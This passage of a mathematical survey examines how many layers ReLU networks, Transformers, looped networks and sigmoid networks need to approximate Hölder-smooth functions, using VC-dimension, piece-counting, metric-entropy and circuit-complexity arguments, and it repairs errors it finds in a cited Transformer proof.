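The piece count also limits the depth of the wide, shallow networks. The function x₁²/2 belongs to the Hölder ball for every s and d, and approximating it to within ε takes at least 1/(4√ε) pieces along the first coordinate. Suppose the width is ε^(-d/(2s)), the most that the optimal fixed-depth networks need, up to a constant. Then

L ≥ log(1/(4√ε)) / log(ε^(-d/(2s)) + 1),

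and as ε shrinks, the right-hand side approaches (1/2) / (d/(2s)) = s/d. So a network of this width needs about s/d layers, a number that does not grow as ε shrinks.

For functions of one variable with s = 10, for example, the width ε^(-d/(2s)) is only 10 at ε = 10^(-20), but the graph needs 2.5 billion pieces. Since 11^9 is slightly below this number, the network needs at least ten layers.

A network with fewer than s/d layers can still work if it is wider, but its width must then be at least of order ε^(-1/(2L)). Yarotsky similarly concluded from the 2017 bounds that networks of growing depth use fewer units than networks with L hidden layers whenever L < s/(2d), at least for s > 2.

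Petersen and Voigtlaender found a minimum depth of the same kind for piecewise smooth functions, which can jump along smooth surfaces, such as a classifier that outputs 1 on one side of a surface and 0 on the other. Let the surface be the graph of a function of d - 1 variables with smoothness s. For a root-mean-square error of ε, the network may be wrong on a volume of about ε², so it has to locate the surface to within about ε². Locating it that precisely takes about ε^(-2(d-1)/s) cells, and their networks have that many nonzero weights.

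They then prove that if a network uses at most order ε^(-θ) weights to approximate a nonlinear function with three continuous derivatives, its number of layers must eventually reach at least 1/(2θ). With θ = 2(d-1)/s, this gives

at least s/(4(d - 1)) layers,

counting the output layer. The requirement comes from the smooth, curved part of the target, not from the jump. The depth of their own networks is within a factor of order log s of this minimum. The minimum is about a quarter of s/d in high dimensions, because the jump doubles the exponent θ, and limiting the number of weights instead of the width doubles it again.

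Both minimum depths rise with smoothness and fall with dimension, the reverse of the bound for fixed width.

| Dimension d | Smoothness s | Depth scale at fixed width, ε = 0.01 | Minimum depth s/d at width ε^(-d/(2s)), small ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10^10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 | 10 |

The fixed-width bound depends on how many bumps fit into the cube, and fewer fit when the functions are smoother. The piece-count argument uses a single curved function, x₁²/2, which needs the same number of pieces for every s and d. But the optimal width ε^(-d/(2s)) is smaller for smoother classes, and a narrower network needs more layers to produce those pieces.

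When d is at least s, as in most high-dimensional problems, the piece-counting bound requires only one hidden layer. The explicit construction for Lipschitz functions of ten variables uses 49 hidden layers, and piece counting cannot show whether that many are necessary.

### Why stronger bounds are hard to prove

At a small fixed ε, the number of units needed to approximate the bump functions grows exponentially with d, however they are arranged into layers. To isolate the benefit of depth in high dimensions, researchers instead look for a depth separation, which is an explicit function that some network of polynomial width (at most a fixed power of d) can approximate but no polynomial-width network with fewer layers can.

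In 2016, Eldan and Shamir showed that networks with two hidden layers can approximate some functions far more efficiently than networks with one. Safran and Shamir then gave a more natural example, the function that is 1 inside the unit ball in d dimensions and 0 outside. Two hidden layers with order d/ε units approximate it to accuracy ε, but for some distribution of inputs, a single hidden layer needs width exponential in d to achieve an error below about 1/d⁴. When trained on 500,000 random points in 100 dimensions, networks with two hidden layers learned the function quite well, while even much larger networks with one hidden layer did significantly worse.

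In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) explain why similar results for deeper networks are difficult to prove. They relate the problem to threshold circuits, which are networks whose inputs are 0 or 1 and whose units, including the output unit, each return 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

Vardi and Shamir take a ReLU network of polynomial width and constant depth that approximates some function, and convert it into a somewhat deeper network. The new network turns the inputs into bits, processes the bits with a threshold circuit and turns the result back into a number. If a much shallower threshold circuit of polynomial size could do the same processing, the whole network could be shallower too. Proving that a function needs many ReLU layers would therefore also prove that some Boolean function needs many layers of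 threshold gates. The table lists the consequences of separating L hidden layers from some larger constant number.

| Hidden layers L | What a separation would prove about threshold circuits | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Some larger constant depth is more powerful than two layers of gates | Open for arbitrary weights |
| 4 | Some larger constant depth is more powerful than three layers of gates | Long-standing open problem |
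| 5 or more | Some larger constant depth is more powerful than L - 1 layers of gates | Natural-proofs barrier |

The natural-proofs barrier, which Razborov and Rudich published in 1997, applies to a broad class of arguments that includes most known proofs of circuit lower bounds. These arguments can't establish limits on circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Threshold circuits with four layers of gates can compute functions that researchers believe are pseudorandom. If they are, a separation in the last row needs a new kind of proof.

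Recent progress on circuits of AND and OR gates does not remove this obstacle, because threshold gates are more powerful. In 2026 OpenAI found an explicit function for which three-layer circuits of AND and OR gates need a size that grows faster than 2^(c√n) for every constant c, where n is the number of input bits. This broke a four-decade-old barrier, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), which improves on bounds of this kind that came after OpenAI's.

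The reduction requires that most inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin and that their distribution not be too concentrated. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) obtains a separation at every depth by dropping the condition on distance. For each L, it gives a function with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant 1 that a network with L + 1 hidden layers and width of order d⁴ can compute, but that any network with L hidden layers and width at most 2^d/(2dL) approximates with a mean squared error of at least 1/24. In 100 dimensions, a network with three hidden layers has at least this error even if its width is 2 × 10^27.

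This theorem uses inputs whose distance from the origin is exponential in d. Shrinking them into a region of ordinary size would make the function exponentially steep, like Telgarsky's sawtooth. Proving a version with polynomial distance and the same Lipschitz constant would solve the open circuit problems.

Safran also cites Hsu and colleagues, who showed that if the inputs are uniform on [-1,1]^d, a single hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function with a bounded Lipschitz constant to any fixed average accuracy. A separation for uniform inputs must therefore use steeper functions or an accuracy that tightens as d grows.

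Requiring exact outputs is another way around the barrier. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) constructs functions of n bits that a network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes exactly. Any network that computes them exactly must have width^depth at least of order 2^n, so polynomial width requires depth of order n/log n. The bound depends on infinite precision. If we round the outputs to exponentially fine precision, a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute them.

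The depth needed to compute the maximum of several numbers also depends on whether the network must be exact. A network with one hidden layer can approximate the maximum of three numbers as closely as we like on a bounded region, but it can never equal it. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) that two hidden layers can represent every continuous piecewise linear function exactly. Zimmermann's *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) gives an exact two-layer network for the maximum of d numbers. The network's second layer has width 2^(O(d log d)), or 9,702 units for five numbers. *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (2023) shows that two layers of width O(d²) can approximate the maximum to any accuracy on the unit cube if the weights are large enough.

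## How many blocks does a Transformer need?

Transformers combine feed-forward layers with attention layers, which let different parts of the input exchange information. In *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, He, Jiao and colleagues (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the number of blocks a Transformer needs to approximate a Hölder ball. For s up to 1 and fixed width, on the order of ε^(-d/s) blocks are enough, and at least on the order of ε^(-d/(4s)) are necessary. With d/s = 4 and ε = 0.01, these powers are 10^8 and 100.

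Results on ReLU networks reduce the upper bound on the number of blocks needed to order ε^(-d/(2s)). If only a fixed number of blocks use attention, the lower bound rises to the same order.

### Inside a block

A Transformer works on a sequence of T vectors, called tokens, which He and colleagues form by cutting the input x into pieces of d/T numbers each. For example, an input with 12 numbers might become three tokens of four numbers. The positional encoding, a fixed vector added to each token, marks the token's place in the sequence.

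Each block begins with self-attention, which replaces the token x_i by

y_i = x_i + Σ_j α_ij · V x_j, where α_ij = e^(a_ij) / Σ_k e^(a_ik) and a_ij = (K x_j) · (Q x_i).

The matrices K, Q and V hold adjustable weights. The scores a_ij measure how strongly token i responds to token j, and the formula for α_ij, called softmax, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. A layer may have several attention heads, which compute such sums with different matrices and add the results. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately:

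z_i = y_i + A₂ σ(A₁ y_i + b₁) + b₂.

The terms x_i and y_i at the start of the two formulas are residual connections, which carry the old values forward. If V is zero, the attention layer changes nothing, so the block is just a feed-forward layer.

### Quantise, encode, look up

He and colleagues measure error in the L² norm, the root-mean-square difference. Their three-part network approximates the target by a function that is constant on each of M^d cells, with M of order ε^(-1/s).

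1. *Quantise.* A stack of dM feed-forward layers rounds each coordinate down to the edge of its cell. As in Nagler's network, the rounding fails in thin gaps between the cells.
2. *Encode the sequence.* A feed-forward layer processes one token at a time and has no access to the others. One attention layer therefore gives each token a code that depends on the whole sequence.
3. *Look up the value.* For each of the M^d grid points and each of the T tokens, two feed-forward layers compare the token with a stored code. If they match, the layers replace the token by the target value.

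A two-token sequence shows how attention can produce such codes. Suppose the first token's scores are 10 and 5. Their softmax-weighted average is 9.967. If a different second token scores 0 instead of 5, the average becomes 9.9995. The result depends on both tokens, although the lower-scoring one barely affects it.

With many grid points, some codes may be extremely close together. For two tokens of one number each and ten cells per side, the guaranteed minimum distance between codes is less than e^(-10^12). The look-up layers need weights about as large as the reciprocal of this distance, which have more than a trillion binary digits.

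The network has dM + 2TM^d + 2 blocks. For d = 4, T = 2 and M = 100, that is about 400 million blocks, only one of which uses attention. The look-up layers can also work in parallel instead of one after another. He and colleagues show that any combination of width and depth whose product is of order ε^(-d/s) is possible, with as few as six blocks.

The proof miscalculates the volume of the gaps. For cells of width δ, it uses (1 - Mδ)^d, which is the volume of the points with *every* coordinate in a gap. The rounding fails if even one coordinate is in a gap, so the correct volume is 1 - (Mδ)^d. If gaps take up 1% of each side in ten dimensions, the proof's formula gives 10^(-20), while the true volume is almost 10% of the cube. Narrower gaps, with a share of order ε² of each side, restore the error bound. They require larger weights but no extra layers, and they make the theorem's condition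 d > 2s unnecessary.

### Fewer blocks are enough

The look-up part uses separate layers for every stored value, so its depth is proportional to the number of grid points. Memorisation results suggest that much less depth would be enough. According to He and colleagues, Kajitsuka and Sato proved in 2025 that Transformers can memorise n sequences of T tokens with about √(nT) weights, up to logarithmic factors, and that this is nearly optimal. For n = M^d grid points, this gives about ε^(-d/(2s)) weights.

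However, the ReLU memorisation networks of Vardi and colleagues can't simply replace the look-up part. Their size grows with the logarithm of the inverse distance between points, and the codes may be so close together that this growth cancels the saving.

A more direct construction avoids the codes. ReLU networks with fixed width and with depth of order ε^(-d/(2s)) approximate the Hölder ball for every s, and a Transformer can run such a network inside its feed-forward layers. This requires tokens with room for a fixed number of extra entries.

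1. *Sort the coordinates.* The positional encoding gives each token a list of markers p_1, …, p_T, in which token j has p_j = 1 and all others zero. For each coordinate u in a token and each position j, a ReLU unit computes σ(u + p_j - 1). Since u lies between 0 and 1, the result is u if the token is in position j and 0 otherwise. The coordinates of different tokens therefore end up in different entries.
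2. *Gather them.* An attention layer with all scores equal to zero gives every token the weight 1/T. Multiplying by T turns the average into a sum, which contains the complete input x. Every token now has a copy of x.
3. *Run the ReLU network.* The remaining blocks leave attention switched off. Their residual connections add the old values z to the new ones, but extra units can cancel them, because z - σ(z) + σ(Az + b) = σ(Az + b) whenever z ≥ 0. This condition holds for x and for the outputs of ReLU units.

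Each layer of the ReLU network takes one block, and the preparation adds only a fixed number of blocks. The Transformer therefore needs at most on the order of ε^(-d/(2s)) blocks for every s > 0, even for uniform error. With d/s = 4 and ε = 0.01, ε^(-d/(2s)) is 10^4, whereas ε^(-d/s) is 10^8.

He and colleagues do not state this result, but they note that fixed-width Transformers contain the fixed-width feed-forward networks. They use this fact only to show that the VC dimension of a Transformer with B blocks is at least of order B².

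### The lower bound

An accurate Transformer, like any accurate architecture, must shatter on the order of ε^(-d/s) points. Bounding how many points a Transformer with B blocks can shatter is difficult. The argument for ReLU networks relies on counting the sign patterns of polynomials, but softmax contains exponentials, so its output is not a polynomial in the weights.

He and colleagues instead use Theorem 8.14 from Anthony and Bartlett's textbook *Neural Network Learning*. Suppose a classifier has W adjustable numbers, and a program computes its answer in at most t steps. Each step is an arithmetic operation, an exponential, a comparison of two numbers, or the output of 0 or 1. Then

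VCdim ≤ t² · W · (W + 19 log₂(9W)).

At fixed width and sequence length, every block adds a limited number of weights and steps. Both W and t are then at most of order B, so the VC dimension is at most of order B⁴. Comparing this with ε^(-d/s) gives

B ≥ c · ε^(-d/(4s)).

The theorem's constants are large. For d = 4, split into two tokens of two numbers each, a block with one attention head and eight ReLU units per feed-forward layer has 58 weights and takes about 230 steps. The theorem then allows a single block to shatter about 700 million points. Slope-1 pyramids on a grid require shattering more points than this only when ε is below about 0.003, so at larger errors this calculation does not rule out a single block.

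### Repairing the proof

The theorem is stated in the L² norm, but the proof compares signs at individual points, which requires uniform accuracy. He and colleagues justify this by claiming that the L² and uniform norms are equal for bounded functions on the unit cube. This is false, because a tall, thin spike can have a large uniform norm and a tiny L² norm. Their own construction is another counterexample, since its average error is small even though its outputs in the gaps between cells may be far from the target.

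The packing argument repairs the conclusion up to a logarithm. It shows that accuracy on average requires a pseudo-dimension of at least order ε^(-d/s) / log²(1/ε). A program needs only a couple of extra steps to compare the output with a threshold, so the pseudo-dimension of a Transformer is also at most of order B⁴. Therefore

B ≥ c · ε^(-d/(4s)) / √(log(1/ε)).

Siegel's method of shifted grids removes even this logarithm for translation-invariant classes. Transformers with an adjustable positional encoding form such a class, since the encoding can absorb any shift of the input. Making the encoding adjustable adds only a fixed number of weights, so the VC dimension is still at most of order B⁴. The resulting lower bound also covers Transformers with a fixed encoding, because they form a smaller class. The theorem of He et al. is therefore correct as stated, but it needs this proof in place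 of the original one.

### When width or sequence length grows

He and colleagues count the steps and weights of the particular network they built for the upper bound, and assume that t, W and B all have the same order. When width and sequence length are fixed, t and W are at most of order B for every architecture, and the lower bound requires only this. The assumption fails when width or sequence length grows.

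If a block has width N, it has of order N² weights. Its feed-forward layer takes of order TN² steps. Attention needs a similar number to prepare the tokens, plus of order T²N to compare every pair. Theorem 8.14 then gives

B ≥ c · ε^(-d/(4s)) / (N^(3/2) · √(T(N + T))).

For fixed T, the denominator is of order N², so a width of order ε^(-d/(8s)) is enough to make the bound trivial. With d/s = 4 and ε = 0.01, this expression is only 10. By comparison, ReLU networks of fixed depth need a width of about ε^(-d/(2s)), which is 10^4 here, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound for Transformers therefore constrains depth very little once the width can grow.

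### The cost of exponentials

Theorem 8.14 also has a sharper form for programs in which at most q of the t steps are exponentials. Up to a constant factor, it gives

VCdim ≤ C · W(q + 1) · (W(q + 1) + t).

The strong dependence on q comes from two older theorems that Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) use in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*. Karpinski and Macintyre showed in 1997 how to bound a VC dimension by counting the connected pieces of certain sets in weight space. Each set is the solution set of up to W equations, each fixing the value of a function of the weights at one input. The inputs may all differ, so each equation can contain q exponentials of its own, for a total of up to Wq. Khovanskii's 1991 theorem bounds the number of pieces, and the logarithm of this bound contains the square of the number of exponentials.

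If every block uses attention, both W and q are of order B, so (Wq)² is of order B⁴. Without exponentials, the same formula gives only order B².

Now suppose that an architecture has B blocks, but only k of them may use attention. At fixed width and sequence length, q is of order k, while W and t are still of order B. The VC dimension is then at most of order (k + 1)²B², and so

(k + 1) · B ≥ c · ε^(-d/(2s)).

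This bound follows from Theorem 8.14 but does not appear in He and colleagues' paper, which uses only the general form. The table shows what it requires for d/s = 4 and ε = 0.01, with constants left out.

| Blocks that use attention | Scale of the total number of blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^4 |
| 10 | 1,000 |
| all | 100 |

For any fixed number of attention layers, the exponent is d/(2s). The ReLU network inside a Transformer attains this exponent with a single attention layer, so the number of blocks these architectures need is known up to constants. The construction by He and colleagues also uses a single attention layer, but its number of blocks is on the order of the square of the number needed.

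The improvement also affects how much data a Transformer needs. He and colleagues combine their bounds into a guarantee for learning a Hölder function from n noisy examples. If training finds nearly the best weights, the expected squared error is at most of order n^(-s/(2d + s)), up to a logarithmic factor. The best possible rate is n^(-2s/(d + 2s)), which ReLU networks achieve up to logarithmic factors. For d = 4 and s = 1, the exponents are -1/9 and -1/3, so reducing the error tenfold takes a billion times as many examples under the Transformer guarantee and a thousand times as many at the best rate. For an architecture with one attention layer and on the order of ε^(-d/(2s)) blocks, the VC dimension is of order ε^(-d/s), and the same calculation gives the best rate up to logarithmic factors.

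If every block uses attention, the lower and upper bounds on the number of blocks needed still have different exponents, d/(4s) and d/(2s). He and colleagues point out that feed-forward subnetworks already have a VC dimension of order B², so a tighter VC bound could not raise the lower bound's exponent above d/(2s). The ReLU construction shows that no other method could either.

It is still unknown whether attention in many layers allows a Transformer to use fewer than ε^(-d/(2s)) blocks. An upper bound of order B² on the VC dimension would rule this out, but a proof that the VC dimension is larger would not settle the question.

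### Hard attention

The gap nearly disappears for hard attention, which gives all the attention weight to the highest-scoring token and can divide it equally among tied tokens. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that a hard-attention Transformer with B blocks and W weights has a VC dimension of at most order BW log(TW). The inputs may be sequences of real vectors, so the bound applies to functions on the unit cube.

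Hard attention depends on the weights only through comparisons of scores. If we fix the outcomes of these comparisons and the on-off states of the ReLU units, the output is a polynomial in the weights, so Warren's theorem applies as it does for ReLU networks. The number of comparisons grows like T³, but the bound depends on it only logarithmically.

For width N, the number of weights is of order N²B. An accurate hard-attention Transformer must therefore satisfy

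N²B² · log(TNB) ≥ c · ε^(-d/s).

At fixed width and sequence length, this gives B ≥ c · ε^(-d/(2s)) / √(log(1/ε)). The bound follows from the paper's theorem and the bump argument, though the paper does not discuss approximation. The ReLU construction still works because equal scores produce the average it needs. The required number of blocks is therefore known up to the square root of a logarithm.

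The table compares the results for fixed width and sequence length, up to constants. They hold for both uniform and average error.

| Attention | Blocks necessary | Blocks sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax in a fixed number of blocks | ε^(-d/(2s)) | ε^(-d/(2s)) |
| Softmax in every block | ε^(-d/(4s)) | ε^(-d/(2s)) |
| Hard attention in every block | ε^(-d/(2s)) / √(log(1/ε)) | ε^(-d/(2s)) |

Yang and colleagues also construct hard-attention Transformers with a VC dimension of at least order BW log(TW/B), close to their upper bound. Part of the construction uses the sequence as a lookup table. T tokens can hold every possible list of about log₂ T labels. The weights only have to encode which list to retrieve, so a single attention step supplies about log₂ T labels.

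### Longer sequences instead of more blocks

The sequence length T can't exceed d if the tokens divide up the input, but a designer could append blank tokens to give the network more room for computation. Dooley and colleagues prove that a softmax Transformer with a fixed number of blocks and weights has VC dimension at most of order T⁴. Each attention layer computes about T² exponentials, and the bound obtained from Khovanskii's theorem grows with the square of that number.

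Theorem 8.14 gives the same order for Transformers without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most practical models include. The theorem does not allow the square root that layer normalisation takes, but Dooley and colleagues' proof does.

By the bump argument, a softmax Transformer that gains accuracy only through blank tokens needs at least order ε^(-d/(4s)) of them. With hard attention, capacity grows only like log T, so T would have to grow exponentially in ε^(-d/s). It is unclear whether softmax can use extra tokens so much more efficiently. The best construction by Dooley and colleagues achieves a VC dimension of order T, but it adapts the positional encoding to the labels.

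They also limit how many digits a fixed Transformer can read from a single number. If an input is a real number between 0 and 1, the network can't extract binary digits beyond a position of order T⁴, even with exact arithmetic. Bit extraction in ReLU networks has a similar limit, which rises with depth.

### Tasks that one layer cannot do

VC dimension can also show that a Transformer with too few layers fails at a particular task. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) proves this for several tasks when the Transformer has a single softmax layer. One of the tasks is function composition, in which the input lists the values φ(1), …, φ(n) of a function and the network must decide whether φ(φ(1)) = 1.

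The proof treats the first token, φ(1), as the input, and the remaining tokens as if they were adjustable weights. For each i from 2 to n, setting φ(1) = i makes the answer depend on φ(i), which can be chosen freely. A network that solves the task therefore shatters n - 1 points. Its softmax layer computes a fraction of the form

(x̄ + ȳ) / (p + q),

where x̄ and p depend only on the first token, and ȳ and q only on the others. If we treat these quantities as given, no exponentials remain, and Goldberg and Jerrum's older bound for arithmetic programs is enough. It follows that either the token size or the network that processes the result must grow like a power of n.

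Theorem 8.14 appears in later work on a simpler task called indexing, in which the network receives n bits and a number i and must output the i-th bit. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) proved in *Indexing* that the number of layers needed can depend on the order of the input. If i comes last, one softmax layer with a fixed number of weights is enough. If i comes first and the network gives its answer at a separate end token, two layers of fixed size are enough, but a single layer needs a number of weights that grows like a power of n. In their experiments with 64 bits, one-layer Transformers consistently failed to learn the version with i first.

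## What do the bounds assume about weights and activation functions?

The lower bound L ≥ c · ε^(-d/(2s)) holds for ReLU networks of fixed width whose weights can be any real numbers and can depend on the target in any way. Other assumptions change how much information about the target the weights can encode, or how much of it the network can use. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on depth at fixed width, omitting constants.

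| Assumption | Depth necessary | Is this depth enough? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, arbitrary real weights | ε^(-d/(2s)) | yes |
| ReLU, no weight larger than a fixed R ≥ 1 | ε^(-d/(2s)) | yes |
| Weights vary continuously with the target | ε^(-d/s) | yes for s ≤ 1 |
| ReLU, fixed number of digits per weight | ε^(-d/s) | yes |
| One ReLU block of fixed size, repeated | ε^(-d/s) | yes for s = 1 |
| Sigmoid, arbitrary real weights | ε^(-d/(4s)) | unknown |
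| Sine or floor, arbitrary real weights | no bound from VC dimension | a fixed depth can be enough |

### Weights that vary continuously

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that if the weights must depend continuously on the target, an architecture needs at least c · ε^(-d/s) weights. At fixed width the number of weights is of order L, so the exponent in the lower bound on depth doubles from d/(2s) to d/s.

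If the weights depend continuously on the target function, achieving an error ε below the bump height η requires the number of weights W to be at least M^d. The proof uses sums of n = M^d bumps, each multiplied by a factor χ_j between -1 and 1, with at least one factor equal to 1 or -1. The lists of factors form the surface of an n-dimensional cube, and each list gives a function f in the Hölder ball. A continuous choice of weights therefore maps this surface continuously into the space of W weights. If W is less than n, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that two opposite lists, χ and -χ, receive the same weights, so the network is the same for f and -f. At the top of a full-height bump, f and -f differ by 2η, so the network misses one of them by at least η.

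With two bumps and a single weight w, the theorem is easy to check. As χ moves halfway round the square from any point to the opposite point, the difference w(χ) - w(-χ) changes sign, so it is zero somewhere along the way.

The proof does not depend on how the network computes its output, so the bound holds for every activation function, including those with infinite VC dimension.

The bound doesn't apply to bit extraction because rounding makes the weights depend discontinuously on the target function. Suppose one weight stores the first decimal digits of two target values, 0.399 and 0.72, as 0.37. If the first value rises to 0.401, the weight jumps to 0.47. Yarotsky notes that the best weights generally depend discontinuously on the target even in shallow networks.

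For s up to 1, depth of order ε^(-d/s) is enough, because a narrow network can interpolate the target on a grid by adding up M^d tent functions one after another. The only weights that depend on the target are its values at the grid points, which vary continuously with the target.

### How many digits each weight needs

If every weight has b binary digits, an architecture with W weights can compute at most 2^(bW) different functions. The Hölder ball contains at least exp(c · ε^(-d/s)) functions that are more than 3ε apart, and no network can be within ε of two of them. Taking logarithms gives, with a new constant c,

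b · W ≥ c · ε^(-d/s).

This argument doesn't need the VC dimension. It works for every activation function and for both uniform and averaged error.

At fixed width, the condition becomes b · L ≥ c · ε^(-d/s). A network whose depth is only of order ε^(-d/(2s)) therefore needs a number of digits of at least the same order in a typical weight. If the number of digits is fixed, the depth must be at least of order ε^(-d/s).

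For d/s = 4 and ε = 0.01, the weights must hold about 10^8 digits in total, ignoring constants. A network could have 10,000 layers with 10,000-digit weights, or about six million layers with 16-digit weights. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes the same tradeoff, in which shallow ReLU networks usually have about ε^(-d/s) weights with on the order of log(1/ε) bits each, while very deep ones have about ε^(-d/(2s)) weights with about ε^(-d/(2s)) bits each.

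About L digits per weight are also enough if no weight exceeds 1. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024) shows that changing every weight by at most δ in such networks changes the output by at most about L(N + 1)^L · δ. Rounding to b digits gives δ = 2^(-b), so the effect is negligible once b is a suitable multiple of L log N. This applies to Nagler's networks, whose weights are at most 1.

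A network can also use more layers instead of weights with many digits. To multiply a number h by 0.1011 in binary, which is 11/16, the network halves h four times and adds h/2, h/8 and h/16 to a running total. Each halving takes one layer, and every weight is 0, 1/2 or 1. The network can do this for a whole layer by keeping separate totals for positive and negative terms, which roughly triples the width. A layer with b-digit weights becomes about b layers with very simple weights. This turns the ε^(-d/(2s)) layers of Nagler's fixed-width networks into about ε^(-d/s) layers, so the exponent d/s for fixed precision can't be improved.

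### Three quantisation regimes

Ou and colleagues work out how weight precision affects the approximation of Lipschitz functions on [0,1]. Their weights have two binary digits before the binary point and b after it. For a given width and depth, three different limits apply as b increases.

| Regime | What limits accuracy | Error at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| Under-quantisation, very small b | Digits in the output | 2^(-(L+1)b) |
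| Proper quantisation, moderate b | Number of different networks | 1/(N²Lb) |
| Over-quantisation, large b | VC dimension | 1/(N²L² log(NL)) |

The first limit comes from multiplying numbers with few digits. At the input x = 1, each layer of weights adds at most b binary digits after the point, so the output is a multiple of 2^(-(L+1)b). With two hidden layers and b = 1, the output is a multiple of 1/8, so the network approximates the constant function 1/16 with an error of at least 1/16, whatever its width. Under-quantisation can occur only if the depth is at most of order log N, so it doesn't affect deep, narrow networks.

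In the proper-quantisation regime, each extra digit allows a better approximation. The networks that Ou and colleagues construct are also memory-optimal here, meaning that they can be stored in a number of bits within a constant factor of the minimum that any encoding of Lipschitz functions needs for the same accuracy. The regime ends when b reaches roughly L times a logarithm. For a network of width 10 with 1,000 layers, that is thousands of digits per weight, ignoring constants. Beyond that point, the VC dimension limits the accuracy and further digits don't help.

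### Limits on the size of the weights

Now let the weights be real numbers between -R and R, with R at least 1. Changing every weight by at most δ changes the output of a ReLU network by at most about (CNR)^L · δ for some constant C. To cover all the network's functions with balls of radius ε, it is therefore enough to consider weights on a grid with spacing ε/(CNR)^L. The logarithm of the number of grid values per weight is of order L log(NR) + log(1/ε). With order N²L weights, the metric entropy is at most of order

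N²L · (L log(NR) + log(1/ε)).

When L is larger than log(1/ε), this is of order N²L² log(NR). Ou and Bölcskei proved in separate work in 2024 that the metric entropy reaches this order.

An accurate architecture must have a metric entropy of at least order ε^(-d/s), because it contains a separate function for each of the well-separated targets. For fixed N and R, this gives L ≥ c · ε^(-d/(2s)), the same exponent as the VC argument. Nagler's networks achieve this exponent with R = 1, so limiting the weights of a ReLU network does not change it.

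Removing the limit on weight size doesn't change the lower bound, because the VC-dimension bound for ReLU networks holds for weights of any size. Large weights matter much more for activation functions that give networks infinite VC dimension.

### Repeating the same layers

A looped network applies one block of layers r times with the same weights each time. Its depth grows with r, but its number of adjustable weights stays fixed. The Goldberg–Jerrum bound, of order W times the number of computing steps, then limits the VC dimension to order r instead of r². An accurate looped ReLU network of fixed block size must therefore satisfy

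r ≥ c · ε^(-d/s).

Each new layer of an ordinary network adds weights and helps extract the digits of existing ones, whereas further repetitions in a looped network only extract more digits from the same few weights. Zhang cites a 2023 construction in which r repetitions of a ReLU block approximate Lipschitz functions with error of order r^(-1/d), which matches the lower bound.

Zhang's own theorem covers the cases between full sharing and no sharing. A ReLU network has P weights, but each is a fixed affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) of k numbers, and only these k numbers may depend on the target. For s up to 1, the best possible uniform error is of order

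(P · min{k, P})^(-s/d),

provided that k is at least 4 and P is large enough. For k at most P, each free number can hold of order P useful digits. With d/s = 4 and ε = 0.01, ten free numbers require about 10^7 weights, while 10^4 free numbers require about 10^4 weights, ignoring constants. The rule that produces the weights has to be simple for k to mean anything. An arbitrary rule could turn a single real number into any list of P weights.

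*On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers* (Xu and Sato, 2024) proves an upper bound for a Transformer that repeats one block r times. Its input consists of T tokens with d/T numbers each. The target functions map sequences to sequences, and reordering the input tokens must reorder the output in the same way. The block's size depends only on d/T, so accuracy can improve only through more repetitions and more precise or larger weights.

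Their network first gives each token a number that identifies its grid cell. It then uses T repetitions to compute a number that identifies the whole sequence. The remaining repetitions look up the output for each token in each sequence. The grid spacing is

((r - T)/2)^(-1/(d + d/T + 1)).

For Lipschitz targets, the root-mean-square error is on the order of this spacing when each token has at least two entries and the weights are large enough. The number of repetitions is then on the order of ε^(-(d + d/T + 1)). With two tokens of two entries each, the exponent is 7, compared with 4 for a looped ReLU network on four inputs. At ε = 0.01, that means 10^14 repetitions instead of 10^8, ignoring constants.

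For looped Transformers, the known lower bound is only about ε^(-d/(2s)) repetitions, because the VC bound for programs with exponentials is of order W²t², which is of order r² when W is fixed. The exponent is 2 in this example, so the best exponent lies between 2 and 7.

Xu and Sato also find that their error bound depends separately on how strongly an output reacts to its own token and to the surrounding tokens. To reduce this problem, they add scaling factors that differ between repetitions. In their experiments, more repetitions improved performance, and the scaling factors improved it further.

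### Sigmoid networks

Replacing ReLU with another piecewise linear activation function changes only the constants in the bounds. For example, Yarotsky shows that a ReLU network can compute any function that a leaky ReLU network of the same depth computes, with at most twice as many units and four times as many weights. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero.

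Sigmoid networks use the smooth function 1/(1 + e^(-t)), so every unit contains an exponential. At fixed width there are of order L weights and L exponentials, and the best general bound on the VC dimension is of order L⁴. The bump argument then gives only

L ≥ c · ε^(-d/(4s)).

Depth of order ε^(-d/(2s)) is enough to approximate Hölder-smooth functions to within ε. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 result that converts approximation bounds for ReLU networks of width N and depth L into bounds for sigmoid networks of width 3N and depth 2L. The conversion doesn't bound the size of the weights. The gap between the exponents is therefore the same as for Transformers with softmax attention in every block.

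A sigmoid network could use this gap only with very large weights. The sigmoid function is Lipschitz, so the metric entropy estimate for ReLU networks also applies to sigmoid networks. If the width is fixed and no weight exceeds a fixed R in absolute value, the depth must again be at least of order ε^(-d/(2s)).

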